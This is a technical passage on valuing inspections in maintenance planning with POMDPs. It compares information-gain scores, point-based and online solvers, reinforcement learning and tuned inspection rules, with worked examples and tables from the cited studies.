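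All of these methods assume that a successful measurement shows the state exactly, although Gao and colleagues also allow noisy free signals. The measuring value is easily adapted to a noisy inspection by changing its second term to the average, over the possible results, of $\min_a\sum_s b^o(s)\,Q_n(s,a)$. But the bound no longer holds, because the agent cannot learn the state exactly at any cost. Suppose a reading for the delicate setting costs only 0.01 but indicates the right adjustment just three times in four. QMDP still picks that setting, and the agent loses 0.26 per period, or 5.2 in total, although measuring in every period costs a total of only 0.2.

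## Scoring measurements by the uncertainty they remove

The one-step rule and QMDP simplify the future but still calculate expected costs. A more drastic shortcut is to ignore costs when comparing measurements and choose the one expected to reduce the agent's uncertainty the most.

The usual measure of uncertainty is Shannon's entropy,

$$H(b)=-\sum_{s\in S}b(s)\log_2 b(s),$$

which is measured in bits. It is zero when the agent is certain of the state and highest when all states are equally likely. The information gain of an inspection is the expected fall in entropy:

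$$I(b,e)=H(b)-\sum_o\Pr(o\mid b,e)\,H(b^o).$$

In his 1956 paper *On a Measure of the Information Provided by an Experiment*, Dennis Lindley proposed this measure for choosing experiments. Engineers who design sensor networks use the second term, the conditional entropy, as an alternative to the value of information. *Conditional entropy and value of information metrics for optimal sensing* compares the two.

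For the machine with a 0.2 chance of damage, the entropy is 0.72 bits. After the 0.9/0.1 inspection, it is 0.89 bits if the result is an alarm and 0.18 bits if the result is clear. The average of these, weighted by the probability of each result, is 0.36 bits, so the information gain is 0.72 − 0.36 = 0.36 bits.

An alarm leaves the agent more uncertain, because a belief of 0.69 is closer to an even chance than a belief of 0.2. The whole fall in entropy therefore comes from the clear result, whereas all of the inspection's monetary value came from the alarm. This contrast depends partly on how the information gain is divided between the two results. Tuisov also writes information gain as the average Kullback–Leibler divergence between the posterior and the present belief. The total is the same, but the alarm then contributes 59% of it.

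### What the score saves

The formula for information gain is the formula for the value of an inspection with $H$ in place of the lowest expected cost. For a single decision, this substitution saves almost no computation, because finding the action with the lowest expected cost under a posterior is about as easy as computing the posterior's entropy. It saves computation when more decisions follow, because the exact step value requires solving a separate planning problem to find $U_n$ at each posterior, while the entropy of a posterior takes only one short sum.

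The agent must still go through every possible result and update its belief for each. Krause and Guestrin make this clear by treating entropy and decision value as two ways of scoring the same posterior. For a single inspection, the agent can avoid writing out the posteriors by calculating information gain as the entropy of the result minus the average entropy of the result once the state is known, here $0.83-0.47=0.36$. Wei (2024) uses this rearrangement in a proof in *Value of Information and Reward Specification in Active Inference and POMDPs*. But it requires the probability of every result, which is the denominator of Bayes' rule, so most of the computation remains.

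### When information gain is the value

Suppose the agent's only task is to state a probability for each state, and its loss is $-\log_2$ of the probability it gave to the true one. If it puts the chance of damage at 0.2, its loss is 2.32 if the machine is damaged and 0.32 if it is sound. Its expected loss is 0.72, which is the entropy of its belief. The agent minimises its expected loss by stating its true belief, so the minimum is always the entropy, and the value of an inspection is exactly its information gain. Tuisov proves this for any finite set of states. Bernardo's *Expected Information as Expected Utility* (1979) had made a similar point, presenting maximising information as a special case of maximising expected utility.

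Like decision value, information gain is therefore never negative and never ranks a garbled inspection above the original. When the clerk from earlier miscopies a tenth of the results, the gain falls from 0.36 bits to 0.21. Information gain can misrank two inspections only if they have no fixed ranking, but this is true of most pairs in practice.

### How badly it can rank measurements

The earlier inspection that detects 60% of damage without false alarms has an information gain of 0.34 bits, slightly less than the 0.36 bits of the 0.9/0.1 inspection. This ranking matches the inspections' values when a repair costs 30. When a repair costs 80, only the 60% inspection has any value, but the information gains don't change.

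Tuisov shows that the loss has no limit. His example has two independent unknowns, which we can picture as the colour of a machine's casing and the condition of its bearing. The agent must order blue or grey touch-up paint, which are equally likely to be right. It must also say whether the bearing is cracked, which has a probability of 0.25. The penalty is 0.05 for the wrong paint and 1 for a wrong answer about the bearing.

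| Measurement | Information gain (bits) | Expected cost without it | Value |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Check the paint | 1.00 | 0.5 × 0.05 | 0.025 |
| Check the bearing | 0.81 | 0.25 × 1 | 0.25 |

An agent that can make only one check and chooses it by information gain will check the paint, which has a tenth of the value of checking for a crack. If the wrong paint causes a loss of $\epsilon$ and the chance of a crack is $q$, the ratio of the two values is $\epsilon/(2q)$, which approaches zero as $\epsilon$ shrinks.

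Entropy depends only on probabilities, so it leaves out how serious each mistake would be. Counting only the uncertainty that bears on the decision doesn't fix this. The agent already does that here, because the colour and the bearing's condition together are exactly what it needs to know to choose correctly. Krause and Guestrin list some scores that partly account for the seriousness of mistakes, such as the variance at each location multiplied by a weight for its importance, but someone has to choose the weights.

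One guarantee survives. If every cost lies between 0 and $L_{\max}$, Tuisov proves that the value of a measurement before a single decision is at most

$$L_{\max}\sqrt{I/2},$$

with $I$ in nats, the unit that results from using natural logarithms (one nat is about 1.44 bits). A result that moves only a little probability between states can change the lowest expected cost only a little, and a small information gain means that results move little probability on average. So a measurement with almost no information gain has almost no value. The reverse does not hold, as the paint shows.

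The bound is loose. The 0.9/0.1 inspection has a gain of 0.248 nats, which limits its value to 35 when costs run up to 100. The value of perfect information gives a tighter limit of 14 and takes less computation. Because the bound grows with the square root of the gain, the agent can be sure that a test is worth less than 1 only if its gain is below 0.0002 nats. Wei proves a similar bound for problems without an end date, with $L_{\max}$ replaced by a multiple of $1/(1-\gamma)$. At a discount factor of 0.95, $1/(1-\gamma)$ is 20, so the bound is even looser.

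### Adding information gain to the cost

Information gain avoids one failure of the one-step rule. The weak 0.6/0.4 test has a one-step value of zero, so an agent following that rule never starts testing. The test's information gain is small but positive, at 0.0186 bits, and a second test adds 0.0182 bits on average, so an agent that scores tests by information gain would start. But it would have no reason to stop, because the gain is always positive for a test that is better than chance, and a price in money can't be subtracted from a gain in bits.

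A mixed score sets an exchange rate. In each period the agent counts

$$k(e)+\sum_s b(s)\,C(s,a)-w\,I(b,e),$$

where $w$ is the amount of money that one unit of information is worth. Araya-López, Buffet and colleagues, in *A POMDP Extension with Belief-dependent Rewards* (2010), introduced a general framework for such problems, the ρ-POMDP. It lets the cost of a period be any function of the belief, whereas the cost in an ordinary POMDP is an average over states.

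They raise the objection that information is always a means to something else, so a well-posed problem should need only ordinary costs. They answer that the designer has sometimes separated looking for information from using it. Someone who surveys unknown ground or keeps an area under surveillance cannot say in advance what they will find or how they will respond. Molloy (2026), in *POMDPs with Lipschitz-Continuous Belief-Dependent Rewards Have Lipschitz-Continuous Value Functions*, mentions the opposite use, in controllers that protect privacy by keeping an observer's uncertainty high.

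Whether the value function stays concave can depend on whether the agent is penalized for the uncertainty that remains or given credit for the uncertainty it removes. Entropy is concave, so a penalty on the remaining entropy keeps the value function concave. Araya-López and colleagues prove this in terms of rewards, and show that planners based on alpha-vectors then need only small changes, with straight lines approximating the entropy curve. Credit for information gain has the wrong curvature, as Wei points out, and the value function may stop being concave. By Li and Pozzi's result, an agent with a value function that isn't concave would want to avoid some free information. This makes sense because a free reading removes uncertainty that the agent could later have received credit for removing.

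These problems are no easier to solve than ordinary POMDPs, and Molloy notes that few methods come with error bounds. Earlier results on how steeply the value function can change covered infinite horizons only for discount factors below 0.5. Molloy extends them to every discount factor below 1. Entropy still needs an approximation because its slope becomes infinite as the agent approaches certainty.

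If the hidden state never changes and there is no discounting, the expected gains from successive inspections add up to the total expected fall in entropy, which cannot exceed the starting entropy $H(b_0)$. An agent that plans exactly with the mixed score will therefore have an expected real cost at most $w\,H(b_0)$ above the minimum. This limit does not apply to a deteriorating machine, because its condition becomes uncertain again after every inspection and the agent can earn the credit each time.

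### An argument for a fixed weight

Most users of mixed scores tune $w$ by trial and error. Cooper and Velasquez (2026), in *Expected Free Energy as Belief-Dependent Utility for ρ-POMDPs*, argue that this is unnecessary and that the right weight is one. They start from active inference, a theory of behaviour from neuroscience in which agents minimise expected free energy. This is how far the expected outcomes fall short of the preferred ones, minus the expected information gain. Cooper and Velasquez prove that planning ahead with this quantity is the same as solving a ρ-POMDP with $w=1$ and information in nats, provided that inspections do not change the hidden state and there is no discounting.

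Their structural inspection benchmark has 8 or 16 components, each faulty with probability 0.3. The agent moves between them at a cost of 0.5 per move and must finally declare each one sound or faulty. A visual check is right 70% of the time and costs 0.5, while a detailed test is right 90% of the time and costs 2. A missed fault costs 50 and a false alarm 5. Correct answers earn 2 for a sound component and 5 for a faulty one. With the signs of the rewards reversed, the averages per episode were:

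| Components | Weight $w$ | Correct diagnoses | Missed faults | Cost |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 8 | 0 | 73.0% | 0.07 | 17.85 |
| 8 | 1 | 87.9% | 0.08 | 20.60 |
| 8 | 5 | 94.9% | 0.10 | 22.82 |
| 16 | 0 | 78.2% | 0.26 | 46.09 |
| 16 | 1 | 86.1% | 0.27 | 45.71 |
| 16 | 5 | 91.4% | 0.24 | 43.51 |

With 8 components, a weight of one made the diagnoses much more accurate and raised the cost by 2.75, about eight times the standard error of either average. The extra accuracy came from fewer false alarms, which fell from about 2.1 to 0.9 per episode, while missed faults barely changed. Under the benchmark's cost settings, the better diagnoses reduced the cost by roughly 8, but the extra tests and travel added between 10 and 11. Cooper and Velasquez call this the best trade-off between reward and accuracy, but the reward already includes the value of accuracy.

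With 16 components, the difference in cost between weights of zero and one was not statistically significant. A weight of five did better than a weight of one on both measures, although the gap in cost was less than two standard errors.

A bonus for information can lower the real cost because these planners look only a few steps ahead, and the bonus can make up for benefits beyond that point. It could not lower the cost under exact planning, since an optimal policy already gives information its full value. The clearest case is a search for a target hidden on a grid of 64 squares, where each scan is noisy and a wrong guess adds 50 to the cost. Looking two steps ahead, the agent found the target 2.5% of the time without the bonus and 66.5% of the time with a bonus weight of one. One or two scans barely narrow down 64 squares, so without the bonus the planner assigns little value to starting,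 as with the weak test.

Wei gives a theoretical version of this argument. An agent that plans as if it would never learn anything more undervalues information, and adding information gain lowers an upper bound on its loss. But the theorem assumes that every step gains at least 2 nats, and a two-state machine has at most 0.69 nats of uncertainty to remove.

### Changing the unit of money

With a fixed weight, the importance of information gain relative to cost depends on the unit of currency. Switching from dollars to dimes multiplies every cost by ten, including the price of the inspection. The value of information also becomes ten times larger, and the best policy stays the same. Information gain does not change, so with a fixed weight it counts for a tenth as much. Wei shows algebraically that multiplying all rewards by $\lambda$ is equivalent to dividing the weight on information by $\lambda$.

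For the machine with a repair cost of 30 dollars, the 0.9/0.1 inspection is worth 10.2 dollars. If costs are recorded in dollars and $w=1$, the credit of 0.248 raises the most the agent would pay to 10.45 dollars, which is harmless. If costs are recorded in hundreds of dollars, the inspection's value becomes 0.102 but the credit is still 0.248. The agent would then pay up to 0.35, or 35 dollars, which is more than either the value of perfect information or the cost of the repair.

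The benchmark has the same weakness. Its eight components start with 4.9 nats of uncertainty in total, so the total credit cannot exceed 4.9, which is small compared with the cost of 50 for a missed fault. If all the costs were ten times smaller, the credit could be almost as large as the cost of a missed fault.

Cooper and Velasquez would reply that the two parts of expected free energy share a unit. In active inference, an agent's preferences are themselves probabilities, and their logarithms are in nats. A cost of 1 then means that the agent prefers one outcome to another by a factor of about 2.7. But their experiments use the reward table directly, to avoid calibrating such preferences. A penalty of 50 therefore need not correspond to 50 nats, and whoever writes the table sets the weight without noticing. In their own formula, the smallest weight that makes an agent test before acting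 is proportional to the scale of the costs.

They also reply, based on their experiments, that the exact weight matters little. Weights from 0.5 to 2 gave nearly the same reward in all their environments, and weights tuned for high accuracy in one environment often did badly in another. This supports a weight of one as a starting point for reward tables of roughly the size they used. But the weights span only a fourfold range, and changing the currency can easily rescale the rewards by more than that. In 100 randomly generated two-state problems, a weight of one was close to the best in only 9% when the agent looked one step ahead and 32% when it looked three.

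They also report other limits. When the penalty for a wrong answer was no larger than the reward for a right one, the agent with a weight of one tested too much, averaging 5.6 tests instead of 3.2 and earning a reward of 0.39 instead of 0.49. Discounting also removed most or all of the benefit. In a medical diagnosis task, the weight of one raised the success rate by 7.8 percentage points without discounting and by 1.0 at a discount factor of 0.95, but lowered it by 1.6 at 0.90. Maintenance plans usually use discounting, and their hidden states deteriorate over time, a case the equivalence proof does not cover.

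### When the score is a reasonable choice

Information gain makes most sense when many people will use the result for different decisions. Lindley (1977), in *The distinction between inference and decision*, observes that every decision depending on an unknown quantity needs the same posterior, so it is useful to work out the posterior separately. A maintenance crew may use the records from a bridge survey this year, an insurer next year and a design-code committee after that. Nobody can list all those decisions and their costs, and a survey designed around one of them might leave the others badly informed.

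Scoring measurements by the uncertainty they remove is also defensible when they have few uses but nobody can say how valuable those uses are. Bernardo argues that scientists typically have no clear idea of the utility of their results, and gives this as a reason to design experiments for the information they provide instead.

An owner who knows what failures and repairs cost is in neither position. Information gain can still help them discard nearly useless tests or keep a short-sighted planner from stopping too early. For the second use, $w$ is a price in money per nat, and the owner can choose it by simulating the policies that different values produce and comparing their real costs.

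## Solving the problem for a limited set of beliefs

The approximations so far leave out later inspections, assume that the state will become visible, or replace cost with entropy. Point-based methods keep all the later decisions and their real costs. They reduce computation by calculating the value function at a limited number of beliefs and using the results to estimate it at the others.

A solver can work with a limited set of beliefs because most beliefs never come up. In the two-period machine problem, an agent that starts with a 0.2 chance of damage can hold only three beliefs at the start of period two: 0.36 if it ran the machine without inspecting, 1 if it found damage and left it unrepaired, and 0.2 otherwise. An exact solver also finds the best plan for every belief in between. With noisy inspections and a longer horizon, the number of reachable beliefs grows as fast as the number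 of branches in the tree of possible futures, so a point-based solver uses a sample of these beliefs.

### One update at one belief

A point-based update finds the best plan for one belief and keeps only that plan's alpha-vector, which lists its expected cost in each state. Pineau and colleagues describe the update for an agent that acts first and observes afterwards. For an agent that inspects first, the update at belief $b$ has three steps:

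1. Put each action $a$ in front of each old vector $\alpha$, which gives the extended vector $g(s)=C(s,a)+\gamma\sum_{s'}T(s'\mid s,a)\,\alpha(s')$.
2. For each inspection $e$ and each result $o$, find the extended vector $g_o$ with the lowest $\sum_s b(s)\,Z(o\mid s,e)\,g(s)$.
3. Combine these into $\alpha_b(s)=k(e)+\sum_o Z(o\mid s,e)\,g_o(s)$, and keep the vector of the inspection with the lowest expected cost at $b$.

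In period two of the example, the vectors are $(0,40)$ for running the machine, $(30,30)$ for repairing it, and $(3,33)$ for inspecting it and repairing only damage. Running the machine in period one and then following these plans costs $(8,80)$, $(30,70)$ and $(9,73)$, respectively. Repairing it in period one instead costs 38, 60 and 39, whatever state the machine starts in.

Without an inspection in period one, the best of these six vectors at a belief of 0.2 is $(9,73)$, with an expected cost of 21.8. With an inspection, the agent can get the cost of 8 if the machine is sound and the cost of 38 if it is damaged. Adding the inspection price of 3 to each gives $(11,41)$, with an expected cost of 17.0. The solver therefore keeps this vector and discards the rest.

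The vector $(11,41)$ gives the exact cost at every belief between about 0.07 and 0.9, not just at 0.2. Outside that range it overestimates the cost by up to 3. Two more updates, at beliefs of 0 and 1, would complete the exact value function.

An exact update has to consider every combination of old vectors across the results. A point-based update is computed at a known belief, so it can pick the best old vector for each result separately. With four choices, three results and 100 old vectors, Pineau and colleagues' update creates 1,200 intermediate vectors, while the exact update creates four million combinations. A point-based solver with 100 beliefs never keeps more than 100 vectors, however long the horizon.

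Leaving out a vector can only raise the estimated cost. If the solver also starts from a deliberately high estimate, such as the largest possible cost in every period, its estimate never falls below the true minimum cost.

### How PBVI and Perseus choose beliefs

Pineau and colleagues call their method point-based value iteration, or PBVI. It usually starts with only the agent's present belief and alternates between updating the beliefs in its set and adding new ones. In one version, for each belief in the set, the solver simulates one period under each choice and adds the resulting belief that is farthest from those already in the set, so the set roughly doubles each time.

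The version that did best in tests also estimates the largest possible cost error at each candidate belief and weights it by the chance of reaching that belief. Choosing beliefs evenly at random, whether reachable or not, worked reasonably well with fewer than 20 states but poorly with 100 or more.

They also prove a limit on the error. In terms of costs, it is at most

$$\frac{(C_{\max}-C_{\min})\,\delta}{(1-\gamma)^2},$$

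where $C_{\max}$ and $C_{\min}$ are the highest and lowest costs of a single period. The distance between two beliefs is the sum of the absolute differences in their probabilities, and $\delta$ is the largest distance from any reachable belief to the nearest one in the set.

This guarantee is very loose. For a two-state machine with costs between 0 and 40 and a discount factor of 0.95, 101 evenly spaced beliefs give $\delta=0.01$ and an error limit of 160, which is more than the cost of five repairs. Lowering the limit to 1 would take about 16,000 beliefs. Pineau and colleagues still report good performance with very few beliefs, sometimes fewer than the number of states. The bound is a reason to spread the beliefs out, but it gives little information about the quality of a particular answer.

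*Perseus* (Spaan and Vlassis, 2011) collects all its beliefs at the start by simulating an agent that acts at random. In each round, the solver repeatedly updates a randomly chosen belief and checks whether the new vector also lowers the estimated cost at other beliefs. It skips any belief that has already improved and stops when no estimate in the set is higher than it was before the round. In the example, the single vector $(11,41)$ would work equally well for beliefs of 0.2, 0.36 and 0.5. Perseus can therefore use a large set of beliefs while keeping relatively few vectors.

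### Closing in on the optimum from both sides

The alpha-vectors of PBVI and Perseus give an upper bound on the lowest possible cost, because they belong to plans the agent could follow. They do not show how much cheaper the best plan might be. Two later solvers, HSVI (heuristic search value iteration) and SARSOP (successive approximation of the reachable space under optimal policies), also calculate a lower bound.

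The lower bound can start from the QMDP assumption that the agent will see the state after its first action. *Sound Heuristic Search Value Iteration for Undiscounted POMDPs with Reachability Objectives* (2024) proves that both bounds are valid when the aim is to maximise the chance of reaching a goal. The same reasoning applies to costs, because free information cannot make the best plan more expensive and updating a valid bound produces another valid bound.

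*Heuristic Search Value Iteration for POMDPs* (2012) explains, for rewards rather than costs, that the solver has to store the two bounds differently. The upper bound on cost is the minimum of a set of vectors, so adding a vector can lower it. Adding a vector can never raise a minimum, and the lower bound has to rise, so the solver stores the lower bound as a list of beliefs with a cost for each and interpolates between them. Because the true value function is concave, a straight line between two such points cannot rise above it. Andriotis and colleagues note that finding the best interpolation takes a linear programme, so solvers use a faster "sawtooth" approximation instead.

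For the two-period machine, never inspecting or repairing costs 22.4, so the optimal cost is at most 22.4. Assuming that the state becomes visible for free in period two gives lower bounds on the cost of each possible first step, which are 15 for inspecting, 18.8 for running without inspecting, and 36 for repairing without inspecting. The solver can immediately rule out repairing without inspecting, because its lower bound is above 22.4.

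The solver then explores inspecting, the first step with the lowest lower bound. If inspecting is as good as that bound suggests, exploring it will lower the upper bound. If not, its lower bound will rise and the solver will switch to another step. When a choice can lead to several results, the solver follows the one with the largest gap between its bounds, because that gap has the most room to narrow.

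If the agent inspects first and repairs any damage, it starts period two with a belief of 0.2, where an update gives an exact cost of 8. Inspecting first therefore costs exactly 17.0. This is below the lower bound of 18.8 for running without inspecting, which proves that inspecting is optimal, so the solver can stop.

In larger problems, the solver stops when the bounds at the starting belief are close enough. According to *Point-Based POMDP Algorithms* (2012), if HSVI stops when they differ by at most $\epsilon$, its policy costs at most $\epsilon$ more than the best one. Starting with tighter bounds, avoiding linear programmes and exploiting zeros in the data made the solver up to about a thousand times faster. Krale and colleagues have since started SARSOP from their own bounds, which assume that the agent sees the state only after a delay. They point out that a bound on the optimum is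 harder to tighten than a bound from a policy, because it has to hold for every possible policy.

A solver can prove that inspecting is optimal without determining what the inspection is worth. In the example, the solver never examined the belief of 0.36, because an optimal agent does not reach it. It computed a cost of 14.0 with the first inspection, excluding that inspection's price, but only bounded the cost without it between 18.8 and 22.4. These figures place the step value between 4.8 and 8.4, and the true value is 7.8. To find the true value, the analyst must also solve the problem with the first inspection forbidden.

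### Subtracting one solved problem from another

To find a life-cycle value or the value of a monitoring system, the analyst solves two problems and takes the difference between their costs at the starting belief. Suppose a solver bounds the cost with optional inspections between $l_1$ and $u_1$ and the cost with monitoring between $l_2$ and $u_2$. The value of monitoring is then between $l_1-u_2$ and $u_1-l_2$, an interval as wide as the two cost intervals combined.

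Andriotis and colleagues did this for two systems, using SARSOP, Perseus and FRTDP, a close relative of HSVI. The first is the three-component system described earlier, which has 27 joint states. With optional inspections, there are four choices for each component, so there are 64 joint choices. With permanent monitoring, the only choice is whether to repair each component, which leaves eight joint choices. The discount factor is 0.95 and an inspection costs 1.

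When readings were right 90% of the time, the solvers took about 1,000 seconds to converge with optional inspections and about 110 seconds with monitoring. SARSOP found a good policy fastest with optional inspections, although Perseus ended with a slightly cheaper one. The policies treated the components differently. In one simulated history with optional inspections, the agent inspected the slowest-deteriorating component about every two years and the fastest-deteriorating one in almost every period.

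Permanent monitoring was worth about 3% of the cost with optional inspections when readings were right half the time, and about 11% when they were always right. Below about 60% accuracy, the agent never paid for an inspection, so the option to inspect was worth nothing.

As mentioned earlier, perfect information saved about 25% of the cost of the best policy without observations. If that cost is 100, free perfect readings lower it to 75. Monitoring at this accuracy is worth 11% of the cost with optional inspections, so the cost with optional inspections must be about 84. The option to buy perfect inspections at a price of 1 therefore saves about 16, nearly two thirds of the 25 that free perfect information would save.

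The second system is the corroding port deck. It has only four condition levels, but the model must also record the corrosion rate and the date, which brings the total to 14,009 states. A visual inspection costs 4.5 and is right 63% of the time in most conditions. A more accurate one costs 7.5 and is right at least 80% of the time, and permanent monitoring provides the same readings for free. The solvers ran for up to 24 hours and produced these costs, with 95% intervals:

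| Solver | Optional inspections | Permanent monitoring | Value of monitoring |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| FRTDP | 198.3 ± 1.0 | 181.1 ± 3.8 | 17.1 ± 4.9 |
| SARSOP | 198.5 ± 2.5 | 184.4 ± 2.2 | 14.1 ± 4.7 |
| Perseus | 199.0 ± 2.8 | 183.0 ± 2.2 | 16.0 ± 5.0 |

Each cost is accurate to about 2%, but the value of monitoring is uncertain by about 30%. An owner could safely accept a system that costs 8 over its lifetime and reject one that costs 25, but could not tell whether one that costs 15 is worth buying. If monitoring were worth only 3, the same absolute error would be larger than the value itself.

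Andriotis and colleagues obtained the last column's intervals by adding the errors of the two costs, which is cautious. If the errors are independent, the intervals shrink to between ±3.3 and ±4.0. But the intervals apply only to the costs of the policies the solvers found, which may cost more than the optimal ones. The optional-inspection problem is harder, and FRTDP took about 24 hours to solve it, compared with about 300 seconds for the monitoring problem. If the policy found for optional inspections is also further from optimal, the table overstates the value of monitoring.

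### Searching from the current belief

Point-based solvers compute a policy in advance. Online planners search only when the agent has to choose, and only through futures that start from its current belief. They sample these futures at random instead of searching the full tree, so they can handle far more states.

Partially observable Monte Carlo planning, or POMCP, builds its sample one simulated history at a time. It draws a state from the current belief, simulates choices and their results, and records the total cost. It favours choices with a low average cost so far but gives a bonus to those it has rarely tried. When a history goes beyond the tree built so far, POMCP finishes it with a simple default policy. After thousands of histories, the agent makes the initial choice that had the lowest average cost, observes the result and starts again from its new belief.

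*DESPOT* (2016) describes a method that samples a fixed number of scenarios, each of which sets the starting state and all later chance events in advance, and then searches for a plan that does well across them. Inspecting ten components with three possible conditions each can produce 59,049 combinations of results, but 500 scenarios can lead to at most 500 of these after any one choice.

A plan can fit the sampled scenarios too closely. If the machine happens to fail in month seven in several of them, the planner may schedule a repair for month six, although nothing about the real machine makes that timing special. DESPOT discourages this by penalising large plans. Its policy is provably near-optimal if a small near-optimal plan exists. In tests, it was competitive with SARSOP on medium-sized problems. On problems with up to $10^{56}$ states, it matched POMCP and sometimes did better.

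Both methods value an inspection only by the costs that follow it in the simulations. This is a weakness when failures are rare. For Straub's steel component, only three or four of 500 scenarios would include a failure within 20 years if nobody replaced the component. One failure more or less could decide whether the planner buys an inspection.

Simulating the resulting policy gives a statistical estimate of its cost. But Krale and colleagues note that POMCP, DESPOT and similar methods usually cannot give a lower bound on the optimal cost, so the owner does not learn how much a better policy could save. Estimating a life-cycle value this way is also slow, because the planner must search again at every decision. If each search takes a second, simulating 10,000 histories of 120 monthly decisions takes about two weeks.

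### Deep reinforcement learning for many components

Systems with many components have too many combinations of choices for either kind of planner to compare one by one. Deep reinforcement learning instead trains neural networks on simulated histories until they produce good decisions.

Andriotis and Papakonstantinou applied it in 2020 to ten components that connect two points in a network. Each component is in one of five conditions, including failed, and deteriorates at one of 50 rates, so there are about $10^{24}$ joint states. Each component also has five possible combinations of inspection and maintenance, so the owner chooses among nearly ten million joint actions every year for 50 years. If the connection is lost, the owner immediately pays 50 times the cost of rebuilding the system.

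Because the components deteriorate independently and inspections give a separate reading for each, the program can keep ten small beliefs instead of one over all joint states. Each component has its own small network, which takes all ten beliefs as input and gives a probability for each of that component's five choices. The networks need 50 outputs in total, instead of one for each of the ten million joint choices.

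Another network, the critic, estimates the total future cost. After each simulated year, the program compares the critic's estimate with the cost of that year plus the critic's estimate for the next one, and uses the difference to correct the critic. If the outcome was cheaper than expected, the program also makes the component networks more likely to repeat their choices in similar situations. The choices are mostly random at first and become less so over the first 2,500 simulated lifetimes.

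Separate networks can't share their choices before acting. If two components are on parallel routes, repairing both in the same year may cut the connection, so the networks have to learn to avoid this from the cost of past shutdowns.

Andriotis and Papakonstantinou compared the trained networks with seven policies based on simpler rules, six of which they had tuned. The best of these policies cost about 42% more than the networks' policy. Inspections cost more under the networks' policy than under the three best rules, but the expected cost of failures was much lower. The rules were therefore far from optimal, though the comparison doesn't show how close the networks came to the optimum.

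They also trained networks under a spending limit for each five-year period. Limits above 25% of the system's rebuilding cost made almost no difference. With limits below 15%, the networks scheduled fewer inspections, which left money for replacing components at 10% of the rebuilding cost each. An inspection is worth less when the owner may not be able to afford the repair it shows is needed.

### A learned policy beside a proven bound

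Estrada-Garcia and Shen (2026), in *Multi-Stage Stochastic Optimization and Reinforcement Learning Approaches for Dynamic Inspection*, compare reinforcement learning with a method that does bound the optimum. They plan which roads or storm drains each inspection vehicle should visit on each shift. The operator sees at the start of a shift which sites have failed, so the problem has no hidden state and visits are valuable for preventing failures rather than revealing them. The results therefore do not measure the value of information, but they show what a bound adds to a learned policy.

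The optimisation method, stochastic dual dynamic integer programming, uses a set of linear functions to underestimate the cost of later shifts. Planning the first shift with these underestimates gives a lower bound on the total cost. Following the resulting policy through every possible sequence of failures gives an upper bound. The method then adds linear functions where its underestimates were too low, and repeats these steps.

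On two road networks with 21 and 42 sites, it found provably optimal policies in between 30 and 841 seconds. The learned policies cost on average 17.6% to 25.5% more than these after 900 seconds of training, depending on the network and the failure model. On larger drainage networks, neither method finished. The table shows the cost of the better version of each method after ten minutes and after two hours:

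| Drainage network | Optimisation, 10 min | Learning, 10 min | Optimisation, 2 h | Learning, 2 h | Lower bound |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 40 sites | 78.08 | 5.64 | 2.88 | 4.39 | 2.81 |
| 80 sites, shared vehicles | 246.39 | 21.21 | 8.62 | 16.00 | 4.42 |
| 80 sites, two separate districts | 11.77 | 64.19 | 6.63 | 10.57 | 4.50 |

After ten minutes, learning gave policies with much lower costs on two of the three networks, but after two hours optimisation gave the lower-cost policy on all three. The gap between the cost of the optimisation policy and the lower bound was then 2.4% of that cost on the first network, 49% on the second and 32% on the third. The lower bound may be well below the lowest achievable cost, so the 49% gap does not show that a better policy could cut the cost by half.

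The bound is equally useful for judging the learned policies, which provide no bounds of their own. On the second network, the optimal cost is between 4.42 and 8.62, so the learned policy costs at least 7.38 more than necessary.

These guarantees apply only to the problem as modelled. Estrada-Garcia and Shen also simulated a small network in which each failure strongly increased the risk to neighbouring sites. The optimal policy for a model without this effect cost 24.42 on average, slightly more than a policy learned from the same model, which cost 24.11. Optimising a model that included the effect reduced the cost to 18.42.

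## Restricting the choice to simple inspection rules

Point-based solvers and trained networks can assign a different response to every belief. Engineers who plan inspections of bridges, ships and offshore platforms usually search a much smaller set of policies. They fix the form of the policy in advance and look for the values of a few parameters that give the lowest expected cost.

Morato and colleagues describe two common ways of timing inspections. Under a periodic rule, the agent inspects every so many years. Under a threshold rule, it inspects just before the estimated annual probability of failure passes a set limit. In both cases the agent usually repairs whenever an inspection finds damage, so the only number to choose is the interval or the limit. Owners often have practical reasons for using these rules, such as needing regular inspection dates.

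### Tuning a rule by simulation

Bismut and Straub (2021), in *Optimal Adaptive Inspection and Maintenance Planning for Deteriorating Structural Systems*, give a full procedure for structures with many components. They build on Straub and Faber, who treated the links between components in a simplified way, and on Luque and Straub, who compared selected plans for a whole structure without formally optimising them. The procedure has six steps:

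1. Pick trial settings, such as the inspection interval and the size of defect that triggers a repair.
2. Simulate one history of deterioration, with a result for each inspection that the rule requires.
3. Update the belief after each result, and repair where the rule requires it.
4. Add up the discounted costs of inspections and repairs, plus the cost of failure multiplied by its probability in each year.
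5. Repeat for many histories and average.
6. Try other settings and keep the cheapest.

Step 3 uses a dynamic Bayesian network, a map of which quantities directly affect which others, repeated for every year. This year's crack depends on last year's crack and on how fast cracks grow in this component, and the inspection result depends on this year's crack. The calculation applies Bayes' rule and then drift, as for a POMDP. Bismut and Straub also include shared quantities that link the components, such as common manufacturing conditions. The computing time for an update grows only in proportion to the number of components.

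The network gives the probability of failure after any set of results, so none of the simulated histories has to contain a failure. This avoids the need to sample rare failures, which makes ordinary sampling slow. Bismut and Straub found that about 200 histories were enough for a good estimate of a rule's cost.

For step 6 they use the cross-entropy method. The computer draws settings at random, ranks them by estimated cost, shifts the random draws towards the best ones, and repeats. This can work even if the computer tests each setting on only one history. It then fits a smooth surface to all the estimates and chooses the setting at the lowest point. As with the fitted value functions described earlier, the analyst should simulate the chosen rule on new histories before quoting its cost.

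The owner can also retune the rule during the structure's life, using real inspection results. Because the old settings are still available, the new ones cannot have a higher expected cost than the old ones if the calculations are exact. Each time, the owner tunes the rule as if it will not be tuned again, much as the one-step rule ignores later inspections.

### What the resulting value means

To value an inspection programme in this way, the analyst tunes one rule with inspections and another without them, and subtracts the costs. Let $\delta_1$ be the amount by which the best rule with inspections costs more than the optimal policy with inspections, and let $\delta_0$ be the same excess without inspections. The calculated value is then

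$$\text{true life-cycle value}+\delta_0-\delta_1,$$

which can be too high or too low.

The value of information calculated under the restriction is too high when the restriction harms the agent without inspections more than the agent with them. For example, the single-decision machine has a failure cost of 100, a repair cost of 30 and a 0.5 chance of damage. If the rule allows repairs only after an alarm, an agent without an inspection can never repair, so its expected cost is 50. With the 0.9/0.1 inspection, the expected cost is 20, so the inspection seems to be worth 30. But an unrestricted agent without an inspection would repair the machine for 30, so the true value is 10.

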